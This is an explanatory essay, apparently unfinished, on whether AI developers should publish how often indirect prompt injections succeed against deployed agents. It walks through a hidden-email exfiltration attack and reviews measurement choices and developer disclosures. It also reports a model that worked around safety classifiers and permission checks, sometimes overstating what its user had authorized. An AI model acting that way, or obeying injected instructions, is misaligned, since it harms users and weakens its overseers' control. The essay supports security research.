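# Should developers publicly report attack success rates for deployed AI agents?

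## How AI agents are attacked and what a success rate counts

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, with little step-by-step instruction. To arrange a meeting, for example, an agent may open the calendar, read the invitations, book a room and write to the other guests. Such work requires it to read a lot of text that its user did not write and may never see. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. Developers test how often these attacks work and express the result as an attack success rate, but people disagree about whether developers should publish it.

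### Why an agent can mistake data for orders

The language model inside an agent takes in text (and often images) and writes text. A surrounding program does everything else. It gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to fetch the ten latest emails, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step from the longer input, and the loop repeats until it writes a final answer. After a few rounds, the input holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and text written by strangers, all in one sequence.

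Engineers have removed the same weakness from older technologies. Callers could once control telephone switches by whistling the right tones, because voices and commands travelled on one line. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this stopped working when the telephone system moved its commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Programmers now use a similar method to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. They pass their own command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data.

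Language models have no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces this problem to how a model works, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

Developers try to add the separation afterwards by labelling each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and by training the model to give tool text no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels hold in several models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different labels so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. When they relabelled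 a whole conversation as the user's words, style outweighed the label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%. The same measure also predicted real hijackings. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

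Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its privileges. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C calls language models inherently confusable and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. Google's Gavish (2026) likewise says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. If they are right, every agent is vulnerable, so it is more informative to measure how often attacks succeed than to ask whether they can.

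### One attack from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a simple example. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model or product before release.) An attacker sends an email that looks like a newsletter but contains an order to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The order may be in white letters on a white background. The recipient sees nothing odd, or never opens the email.

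Later the recipient asks an agent to summarize the inbox. The agent calls its email tool, which returns the text of each message, including the hidden line, because the tool reads text regardless of its color. The model's input now contains two requests, one from the user and one from a stranger. If the attack works, the model treats the stranger's request as part of its task. It writes one tool call to find the past month's messages and another to forward them, and the surrounding program carries out both. The mail server allows this because the requests come from the user's account with the user's permissions. The agent then writes the summary, and unless it mentions the forwarding, the user sees nothing unusual.

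The attacker did not need to break into anything or know who the victim was. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. The damage depends on what the agent can do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) contrasts an attack on a chatbot, which produces bad text, with one on an agent, which can let the attacker take over the user's computer.

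Specialists call this kind of attack indirect because the instruction arrives inside a document, email or calendar invitation. Google (2025) contrasts it with direct injection, in which the attacker types the malicious command into the prompt. The indirect kind is what matters for agents, so "prompt injection" refers only to it from here on.

### From one attack to a rate

A tester who wants to know how often the email trick works sets up a copy of the situation, runs the agent and checks whether the messages went out. Each run is a trial. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, under a stated test:

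$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful trials}}{\text{all trials}}$$

An attack with a low success rate can still affect many users. If 1% of trials succeed and a thousand similar agents read the email, about ten of them forward their users' messages. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, said of an earlier set of Anthropic results that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

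The formula doesn't define a trial, and testers count trials in several ways. A hypothetical test might have 10 scenarios, each pairing one user task with one attacker goal. The attacker gets 10 attempts at each scenario, or 100 in all.

| Scenario | Successful attempts out of 10 | First success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | attempt 1 |
| B | 3 | attempt 4 |
| C | 1 | attempt 9 |
| The other seven | 0 each | none |

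The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 3 out of 10, or 30%.

Success within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker allowed *k* attempts succeeds at least once. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) estimates it as the share of scenarios that break within the first *k* attempts. With one attempt, only scenario A breaks, so the figure is 10%. With five, A and B break, so it is 20%. With all ten, it is 30%, the same as the per-scenario rate.

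Counting the first *k* makes sense when each attempt builds on the last. If the ten attempts are unrelated and their order is an accident, a tester can average over every possible choice of *k* attempts instead. For a scenario with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that *k* of them, picked at random, include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With *k* = 5, this comes to 100% for scenario A, about 92% for B, 50% for C and zero for the rest, an average of about 24%.

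So the success rate for the same hundred attempts can correctly be reported as 10%, 20%, 24% or 30%, and a reader can't calculate one of these figures from another. If each scenario had exactly one of the ten successes, the per-attempt rate would still be 10%, but the per-scenario rate would be 100%.

### The choices behind the number

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success and which attempts are included. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Without the second condition, a test would find at least as many successes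 in the same attempts. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organizers divide by all attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by only the attempts that participants thought worth submitting would give 12.8%.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that only had to corrupt the agent's answer succeeded on about 41% of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on about 8%. An average of the two doesn't show which kind of attack a user should worry about. The same problem arose when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five attacker goals, described in its *Technical Blog*, that ranged from sending a harmless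 email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, with the harmless email and the ransom weighted equally.

An attack success rate also depends on the surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works and can be attacked. Anthropic tests four surfaces: code, connected tools, a desktop that the agent operates by mouse and keyboard, and the browser. Each gives attackers different places to hide injections. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, these included code comments and configuration files, the message fields of tool results, and on-screen advertisements and sidebars. An agent that resists injections in code may fail to resist one on a web page, so a rate is nearly meaningless unless the surface is stated.

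The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies from run to run even when the input stays the same. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, though the attacks themselves had not improved. An attacker who can send another email for free benefits from such repeats, unless each failure risks detection.

The success rate also depends heavily on whether the attacker can learn. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker revises attacks in response to what the agent does. CAISI tested a Claude model from October 2024 with known attacks, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Then its staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Newer models show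 a similar gap. In *BrowseSafe++*, fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of 1,024 tasks for each of seven agents, and adapted ones succeeded on between 31% and 95%. Part of that increase comes from extra tries, since the fixed injection had one and the adaptive attacker had up to 64, but CAISI's tests with repeated attacks suggest that more tries alone would not raise the rate that much.

Adaptive attackers also differ in how much they know. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker refines an injection using the agent's responses, and the tester then tries it on varied conversations that the attacker has not seen. Anthropic lets its attackers in the coding and desktop tests train on the same scenarios it scores, and warns that real attackers rarely have that advantage. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses but predicts losses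 poorly. No attack success rate gives the chance that a particular user's agent will be hijacked in a given week, because that also depends on how often attackers try.

The last choice is whether to leave on the safeguards, which are protections that a developer adds around the model in a product. Anthropic uses one classifier to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and another to block dangerous actions. In its browser attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, and none succeeded with both classifiers running, a setup closer to what people use.

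### Two things the rate does not count

Agent hijacking is often confused with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk a model into something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a drug, whereas in a hijacking the user is the victim. Willison (2024) complained of people who wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a prompt injection requires a mixture of trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters in the model itself. Ye and colleagues, however, count some jailbreaks as prompt injections, because both can work by imitating a voice with more authority. The two still need different measurements. Anthropic tests how its models handle malicious users by counting refusals of harmful requests, but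 a model could refuse every such request and still be hijacked into forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger.

An agent can also do harm without being attacked. Anthropic found rare cases in internal use where Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorized. Such behaviour may worry users more than injections do, but an attack success rate doesn't include it because it involves no attack.

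### The question

Should developers publish, in a standard form, how often prompt injections succeed against the agents that people are using?

The question is about deployed agents, which include whatever safeguards the developer ships. Also reporting the attack success rate for the model without those safeguards can be useful, but that figure may describe something no customer can run. For example, Anthropic notes that the injection detector is always on in its agent product Claude Cowork, so the "without safeguards" column in its browser results doesn't match any real version of the product.

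The question concerns success rates, which measure how often attacks work. A developer can publish these rates without releasing the payloads, the text or files that carry out the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues did roughly this. They published the attack success rate for each of the 13 models by name. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. They publicly released only the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.

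## What developers publish today

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues, which reports attack success rates for named models. The three companies follow no common format in their own documents. Most companies that sell agents publish no results from their own safety tests.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey and covers what the public could learn about 30 agents as of December 31, 2025.

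The Index started from 95 candidates that language models had found through searches. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and handle general tasks without a programmer to set it up. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 agents selected are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five work mainly in a browser or on a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where businesses set up agents for their own work.

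Seven of the authors used documentation, websites, demos and papers to fill in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each covered the subjects they knew best across all the agents, and a colleague checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied at all, and four companies sent substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers were more willing to publish what their agents can do, and nine of the 30 agents had scores on capability benchmarks.

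Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, and chat applications had the lowest, at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight filled. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had one filled.

An empty field means that the annotators found nothing public, though the company may have run tests without publishing the results. The annotators ran no tests themselves, relied on documents in English and Mandarin, and left out specialized agents, such as those that only write code or do legal analysis. "Internal safety results" is also a much broader category than attack success rates, since it would include a test of how often an agent refuses harmful requests. So at the end of 2025, at most five of the 30 agents had a published injection rate from the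 developer's own tests of that agent. The Index doesn't show how many developers had published such a rate for the model inside the agent, because the annotators looked for facts about the agent itself.

### Four developers in spring 2026

Almost all the agents in the Index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the safety documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also matter for agents built by other companies. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what these three companies and Meta had published by the end of spring 2026.

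| Developer and model | What it tested | Attacks | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Connected tools, code, desktop, browser | Included adaptive attacks | In the browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published injection test | None described | A claim of increased resistance, without a rate |
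| Meta, guardrails for its Llama models | Tasks from a public benchmark | The benchmark's own | 17.6% of attacks succeeded without the guardrails and 1.75% with them |

Anthropic's browser figures come from the system card it published on May 28. Professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack systems to test them, got ten tries at each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. If the rates cover all 1,290 tries, 31.5% is about 400 successful hijackings and 0.5% is six or seven. Both figures are for the model with "thinking" on, which means it writes out its reasoning before it acts. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded.

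Anthropic also reported how other Claude models did in the same browser test without safeguards. Attackers hijacked the older Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts, and Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale, in 5.9%. Publishing several scores from one fixed test lets readers see a trend across models.

For coding, the per-attempt attack success rate was 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Opus 4.8's browser rate was much higher than its coding rate without safeguards, but lower with them. The comparison is rough because an automated attacker carried out the coding test, but it suggests that safeguards can change which surface looks riskiest. Anthropic also reported that the coding results were worse than those of the previous model, Opus 4.7.

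OpenAI's single score for GPT-5.5 covered connectors, which link a model to services such as email or file storage. It was a robustness score, the share of attacks that fail. The score fell from 0.998 for the preceding model, GPT-5.4-thinking, to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteen times as high. OpenAI published both scores without presenting the change as a regression.

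Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number. Its report under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, covered testers' attacks in several areas, but not prompt injection. But Google has described measuring attack success rates with an automated attacker, and its researchers published some in 2025. One of their attack methods generates many injections, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones. According to SecurityWeek, this method's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) said it used an automated attacker to write realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request.

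*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow a system card from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. Google's 2025 research meets the first part of this standard because it reports a measurement, even though the measured rate was still above half, but the claim about Gemini 3 gives the reader no measurement.

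Meta tested two guardrails that developers can add to an agent: PromptGuard 2, a classifier, and AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's behavior. On 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the two guardrails together stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This result doesn't include the attack success rate for any agent that Meta offers to the public.

### What changed by December

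OpenAI changed its practice most. For GPT-5.5 it reported only a score for connectors, but its June 2026 system card for three GPT-5.6 models also included one for function calling, in which a model uses tools by writing structured commands. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the flagship model, Sol, scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on function calling. About 9% of attacks in the second test therefore succeeded, which the connectors score alone would not have shown.

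By then OpenAI had concluded that its latest models scored too close to the maximum on the usual tests for the results to reveal much. It trained a model called GPT-Red to write attacks and found earlier OpenAI models highly vulnerable to them. On August 3 it added the new results to the GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded most often against the flagship model, Sol, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

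OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, drops the "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Replacing an easy test with a harder one makes sense, but the change ended the connectors series after three models had scored 0.998, 0.963 and 1.000. It also means there is no GPT-6 Astra score to compare with Sol's 0.910 on function calling.

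The 0.21% rate may be low partly because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such split for prompt injection.

The same card also reports an outside test, which partly addresses this problem. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled. The attacks covered code, connected tools and desktop use. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra therefore also improved on Sol against attacks that OpenAI had not written, though by a smaller factor than against GPT-Red. The 8.5% is much higher than the 0.21% partly because it allows the attacker 15 tries.

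On September 29 OpenAI added tests of its product Dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent has its own cloud computer and browser and reads new email as part of its work. GPT-Red knew the agents' tools, task and rules about when to ask the user for permission. In one test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email in response to what the agent did. It did this 100 times, making 2,638 valid attempts in all, and none succeeded.

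These results are for a deployed agent, which is what a user needs, but they don't rule out successful attacks. If each of the 100 chains of revised emails counts as one trial, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain at the usual 95% confidence level. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain, but judges them acceptable because an attacker usually needs a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. OpenAI gives no success rate for the human attacks, so a reader who sees only the numbers would miss the weaknesses the testers found.

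Anthropic kept closer to its earlier practice. From its 319-page June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) drew a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on code, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic summarized the results more modestly, calling Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. It said Mythos 5 scored between those two models on code and desktop tests, but had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In its card for the smaller Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a particular improvement over Sonnet 4.6 in resistance to prompt injection, based partly on a new benchmark.

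The card for Fable 5.1 again gave attack success rates for browser use with and without safeguards. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mowshowitz says Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A rate for "the model" could therefore apply to either product, so readers have to check which safeguards were on.

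In October 2026, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* alongside the new model's card. The report covers Google's mitigations and its assessment of severe risks. Its section on adversarial robustness deals with jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, so the results don't measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed.

Google also publishes cards for its models more than for its products. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards that the company published or updated between February and November 2026, and none is named for an agent product. The card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, one of the four agent-specific cards in the Index, dates from October 2025.

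Meta's disclosures now cover a model as well as guardrails. VentureBeat had written that Meta had no card for a closed model, one whose inner workings the developer doesn't release, but *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines a Safety & Preparedness Report for Meta's Muse Spark.

### Agents built on other companies' models

A company can sell an agent without having trained the model inside it. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, is one of the most autonomous products in the Index, and users have little opportunity to step in once they give it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark scores for Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but the Index records no account of how the company tested Comet or of the results. The missing information matters because outside researchers had already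 found several ways to hijack Comet in 2025.

The developers of seven agents in the Index describe defenses against prompt injection. These descriptions help security teams understand the products, but they don't show how often attackers get past the defenses.

Enterprise platforms tend to publish a different kind of evidence, such as certificates of compliance with security and privacy standards. HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets a business create agents by filling in templates, lists such certificates. It also reports that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into the system, but publishes neither the test's method nor its results. The certificates can show a buyer whether the company manages customer data properly, but an agent on a well-run server can still obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

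Breeze also uses protective software from Purple Llama, the Meta project that includes the guardrails in VentureBeat's comparison. Buyers can't assume that Meta's 1.75% applies to Breeze, because both the agent and the attacks would be different. Meta measured its own choice of guardrails on benchmark tasks, while Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and works with a company's internal databases.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody controls the whole agent. OpenAI trains the model but doesn't decide what a HubSpot customer connects to it. HubSpot builds the platform but can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect how the model works. The customer also chooses some of the protections. By default, Breeze asks a human to approve actions, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Nine products in the Index let users choose among models from different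 providers. A platform with three models and two approval settings would have six combinations to test on each surface.

This is a fair objection to asking a platform for one rate that covers every customer. It's a weaker excuse for publishing nothing, since the platform controls its default settings and could test an agent built from its own templates. OpenAI's tests of dots show that a company can test the assembled product as well as the model, though this was easier for OpenAI because it controlled both.

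### Why a product's rate doesn't apply to the API

Companies that build on someone else's model usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Using an API changes who runs the safeguards. When a person uses Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, Anthropic supplies the program around the model, with safeguards built in.

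A customer who uses the API writes the agent's program and runs its tools, so the agent lacks Anthropic's product safeguards unless Anthropic also offers them through the API. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic did not do so for Opus 4.8. The 0.5% attack success rate for browser use applied to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork with all their safeguards, so a company that built its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 could not claim that rate.

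The 31.5% rate is the better starting point for that company because it describes the model without safeguards, but it isn't the company's own rate either. An agent that can read only a few trusted sites gives an attacker fewer openings than Anthropic's test did, while one with broad permissions and careless instructions could be more vulnerable. VentureBeat therefore advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their setup and to run their own injection test before deploying an agent.

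Even a product's written instructions can make a large difference. OpenAI tested how often its models took harmful or unauthorized actions in simulated workplaces, with and without the default policy that tells an agent when to ask the user first. The tests used ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, so they don't measure prompt injection, but they show how much protection a customer may lose by leaving out part of a product. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the gap between a product and the bare model can vary widely between models, a customer can't estimate it by applying the ratio from an older system card.

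## The main positions on public reporting

Some people want every developer to publish attack success rates in a standard form. Others would share the figures only with governments, customers under contract and other developers. A third group would leave publication to independent testers, and a fourth thinks a success rate is the wrong thing to report. Few of the people below were writing about success rates alone, and several support more than one of these views.

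### Publish standardized rates

The economic argument for publication goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", used cars with hidden faults. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

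Akerlof showed that this can go on until nobody trades. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. If buyers could see the quality, every car would change hands. But at any price *p* in that range, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at

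$$\frac{3}{2}\times\frac{p}{2}=\frac{3}{4}\,p$$

That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys.

Unlike owners of used cars, developers of agents choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for an agent that resists prompt injection, which costs $70 to provide, and $60 for one that doesn't, which costs $40. If half the agents are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay $80 for either. Developers then earn $10 on a secure agent and $40 on an insecure one, so they have a reason to spend less on security. The price falls as they do, and once fewer than a quarter of agents are secure, it drops below $70 and developers lose money on secure agents. If buyers could see the difference, developers would earn $30 on a secure agent and $20 on an insecure one.

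Used-car buyers also tend to discover a car's faults by driving it, but an agent's user may never notice a hijacking, so users' experience does less to correct the market.

In theory, developers of secure agents could solve this by publishing their own rates, because buyers would then assume the worst of anyone who stayed silent. VentureBeat similarly advises buyers to ask every vendor for a success rate on each surface and to count a missing answer as a risk. Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how such rates could help a buyer. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a desktop, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Given these results, a buyer could reasonably decide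 to use the model for code but not on the desktop.

Not publishing an attack success rate hurts a developer only if buyers notice the omission and can compare the rates that others publish. If buyers can't compare them, a developer with a weak product can publish a good score from an easy test. Staufer and colleagues report that the companies in their Index describe their safety principles in general terms and release the supporting evidence selectively, and they suspect a mild form of "safety-washing". They conclude that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to require structured reporting.

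Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) discuss a system for verifying who built an agent and what record that developer has. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, they argue that developers whose agents keep performing badly would lose customers, which would start a "race to the top". Published attack success rates could add to this competition, though they don't propose them.

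The security researcher Michael Bargury bases his argument on the user's right to choose. Software vendors usually ask researchers to report a flaw privately and wait for a fix. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury (2025) argues that prompt injection has no fix. A vendor can block one malicious prompt, but another will work, often on the same day, and calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence.

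Bargury sees prompt injection as a consequence of a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, so each vendor has to decide how much risk to accept for more power. Bargury puts open-ended agents such as OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer use at the high-power, high-risk end of the range. Users have to live with the vendor's choice, and Bargury thinks they deserve to know what it was.

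Bargury would therefore treat prompt injections like malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run malicious programs, so researchers quickly share the hash of each new one instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a patch. The hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, lets other defenders recognize the program, but nobody claims that adding one hash to a blocklist fixes malware.

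The comparison is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't show what developers should disclose. A hash identifies a malicious file without letting anyone run it, whereas publishing the text of a prompt injection gives readers the attack itself, and attackers can evade an exact match by changing the wording slightly. Bargury asks for vivid demonstrations and disclosures about an agent's architecture, not for success rates. Still, if users deserve to know how an agent trades off power and risk, publishing its attack success rate is one way to tell them.

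Trade groups mainly object to mandates. TechNet, which represents American technology companies, warned the US government in March 2026 that rigid or premature mandates could lock in security practices before anyone knew which methods worked best, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A required prompt injection test could also become outdated, as OpenAI's connectors test did before the company dropped it.

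A reporting standard could do real good or real damage even if it were voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect that courts would use a published government standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and that federal buyers and insurers would include it in their own requirements. They also point out that compliance costs weigh more on small firms.

### Share rates privately

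Arguments for keeping success rates private are harder to find in print, partly because much of the public debate is about other topics. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 responses to a US government request for information on agent security. Their ten main takeaways include requests for benchmarks, a vulnerability database and new definitions of an incident, but none is about whether to publish success rates.

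The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, is the closest to a named advocate of this position. CCIA (2026) warned that mandatory public disclosures must not give attackers a roadmap to a model's weaknesses, but it doesn't mention success rates. It also calls the lack of standardized testing a significant barrier to adopting agents, and it wants companies that build on a model to get clear documentation of the model's limits. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the leading developers' industry body, likewise asks for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection but takes no position on publishing the results.

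The rest of the argument has to come from the wider debate about disclosure. In November 2025 the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued against publishing prompts that had worked in attacks. Cox, quoted in Miessler's *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), reasoned that publishing an ordinary flaw does some good because the vendor can patch it, but that a vendor that blocks 50,000 malicious prompts still leaves an almost endless number of variations. An attacker can take one published prompt and keep changing it until it works.

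Cox and Bargury agree that no fix is coming. Bargury concludes that secrecy gains nothing, while Cox concludes that publication helps only the attacker. Miessler, who also works in AI security testing, disagrees with Cox. He argues that published prompts teach capable attackers little, because they already know how to generate and combine injections automatically, and that defenders do learn from real attacks. He considers a defense worth having even if it stops only between half and 90% of them.

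Cox was writing about prompts, which a success rate doesn't reveal, but a published rate could still help an attacker choose which product to attack. Suppose an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand users of either of two agents, and it works 1% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. Choosing the second means 200 hijackings instead of ten. Without public figures, the attacker would have to test both agents to learn this, which takes time and risks detection.

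Publishing can also hurt developers that report honestly. A developer that runs hard tests on its agent and reports bad results gives journalists and competitors a number to quote, which a developer can avoid by publishing nothing. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for releasing the Opus 4.6 figures, but the same article used them to argue that the weakness they measured was the one researchers had just exploited to steal files through Claude Cowork. That demonstration used earlier models. If developers expect more embarrassment than praise, they may choose easier tests or stop publishing. They could still share the results of harder tests confidentially.

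Some private sharing already happens. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and its classifier for finding jailbreaks, and the researchers found several prompt injection attacks. Anthropic also publishes success rates, so its private sharing supplements publication. Large customers could ask for figures under a confidentiality agreement, and developers could compare results through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Individuals and small businesses, who rarely negotiate a contract with an agent's developer, would get no figures from these arrangements.

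The recipient of confidential results can also withhold unfavorable ones. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers attacked AI systems under a US government program and found 139 new ways to break them. The government never released the study.

One compromise is to keep the attacks secret and publish the results. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from a small research institute called TAIRC, proposes two records of every test. The public record would give the versions tested, the threats considered, the scoring rules, the serious kinds of failure and the remaining risk. A restricted record would hold the exact payloads, full transcripts and any attack routes that are still open. TAIRC includes the public record partly because bad results can disappear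 in a confidential annex. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* similarly suggests telling developers about jailbreaks first and the public when it is safe.

A success rate would fit easily into TAIRC's public record. Publishing it there would address Cox's worry about reusable prompts, but an attacker could still use the rates to pick a target.

### Let independent testers publish

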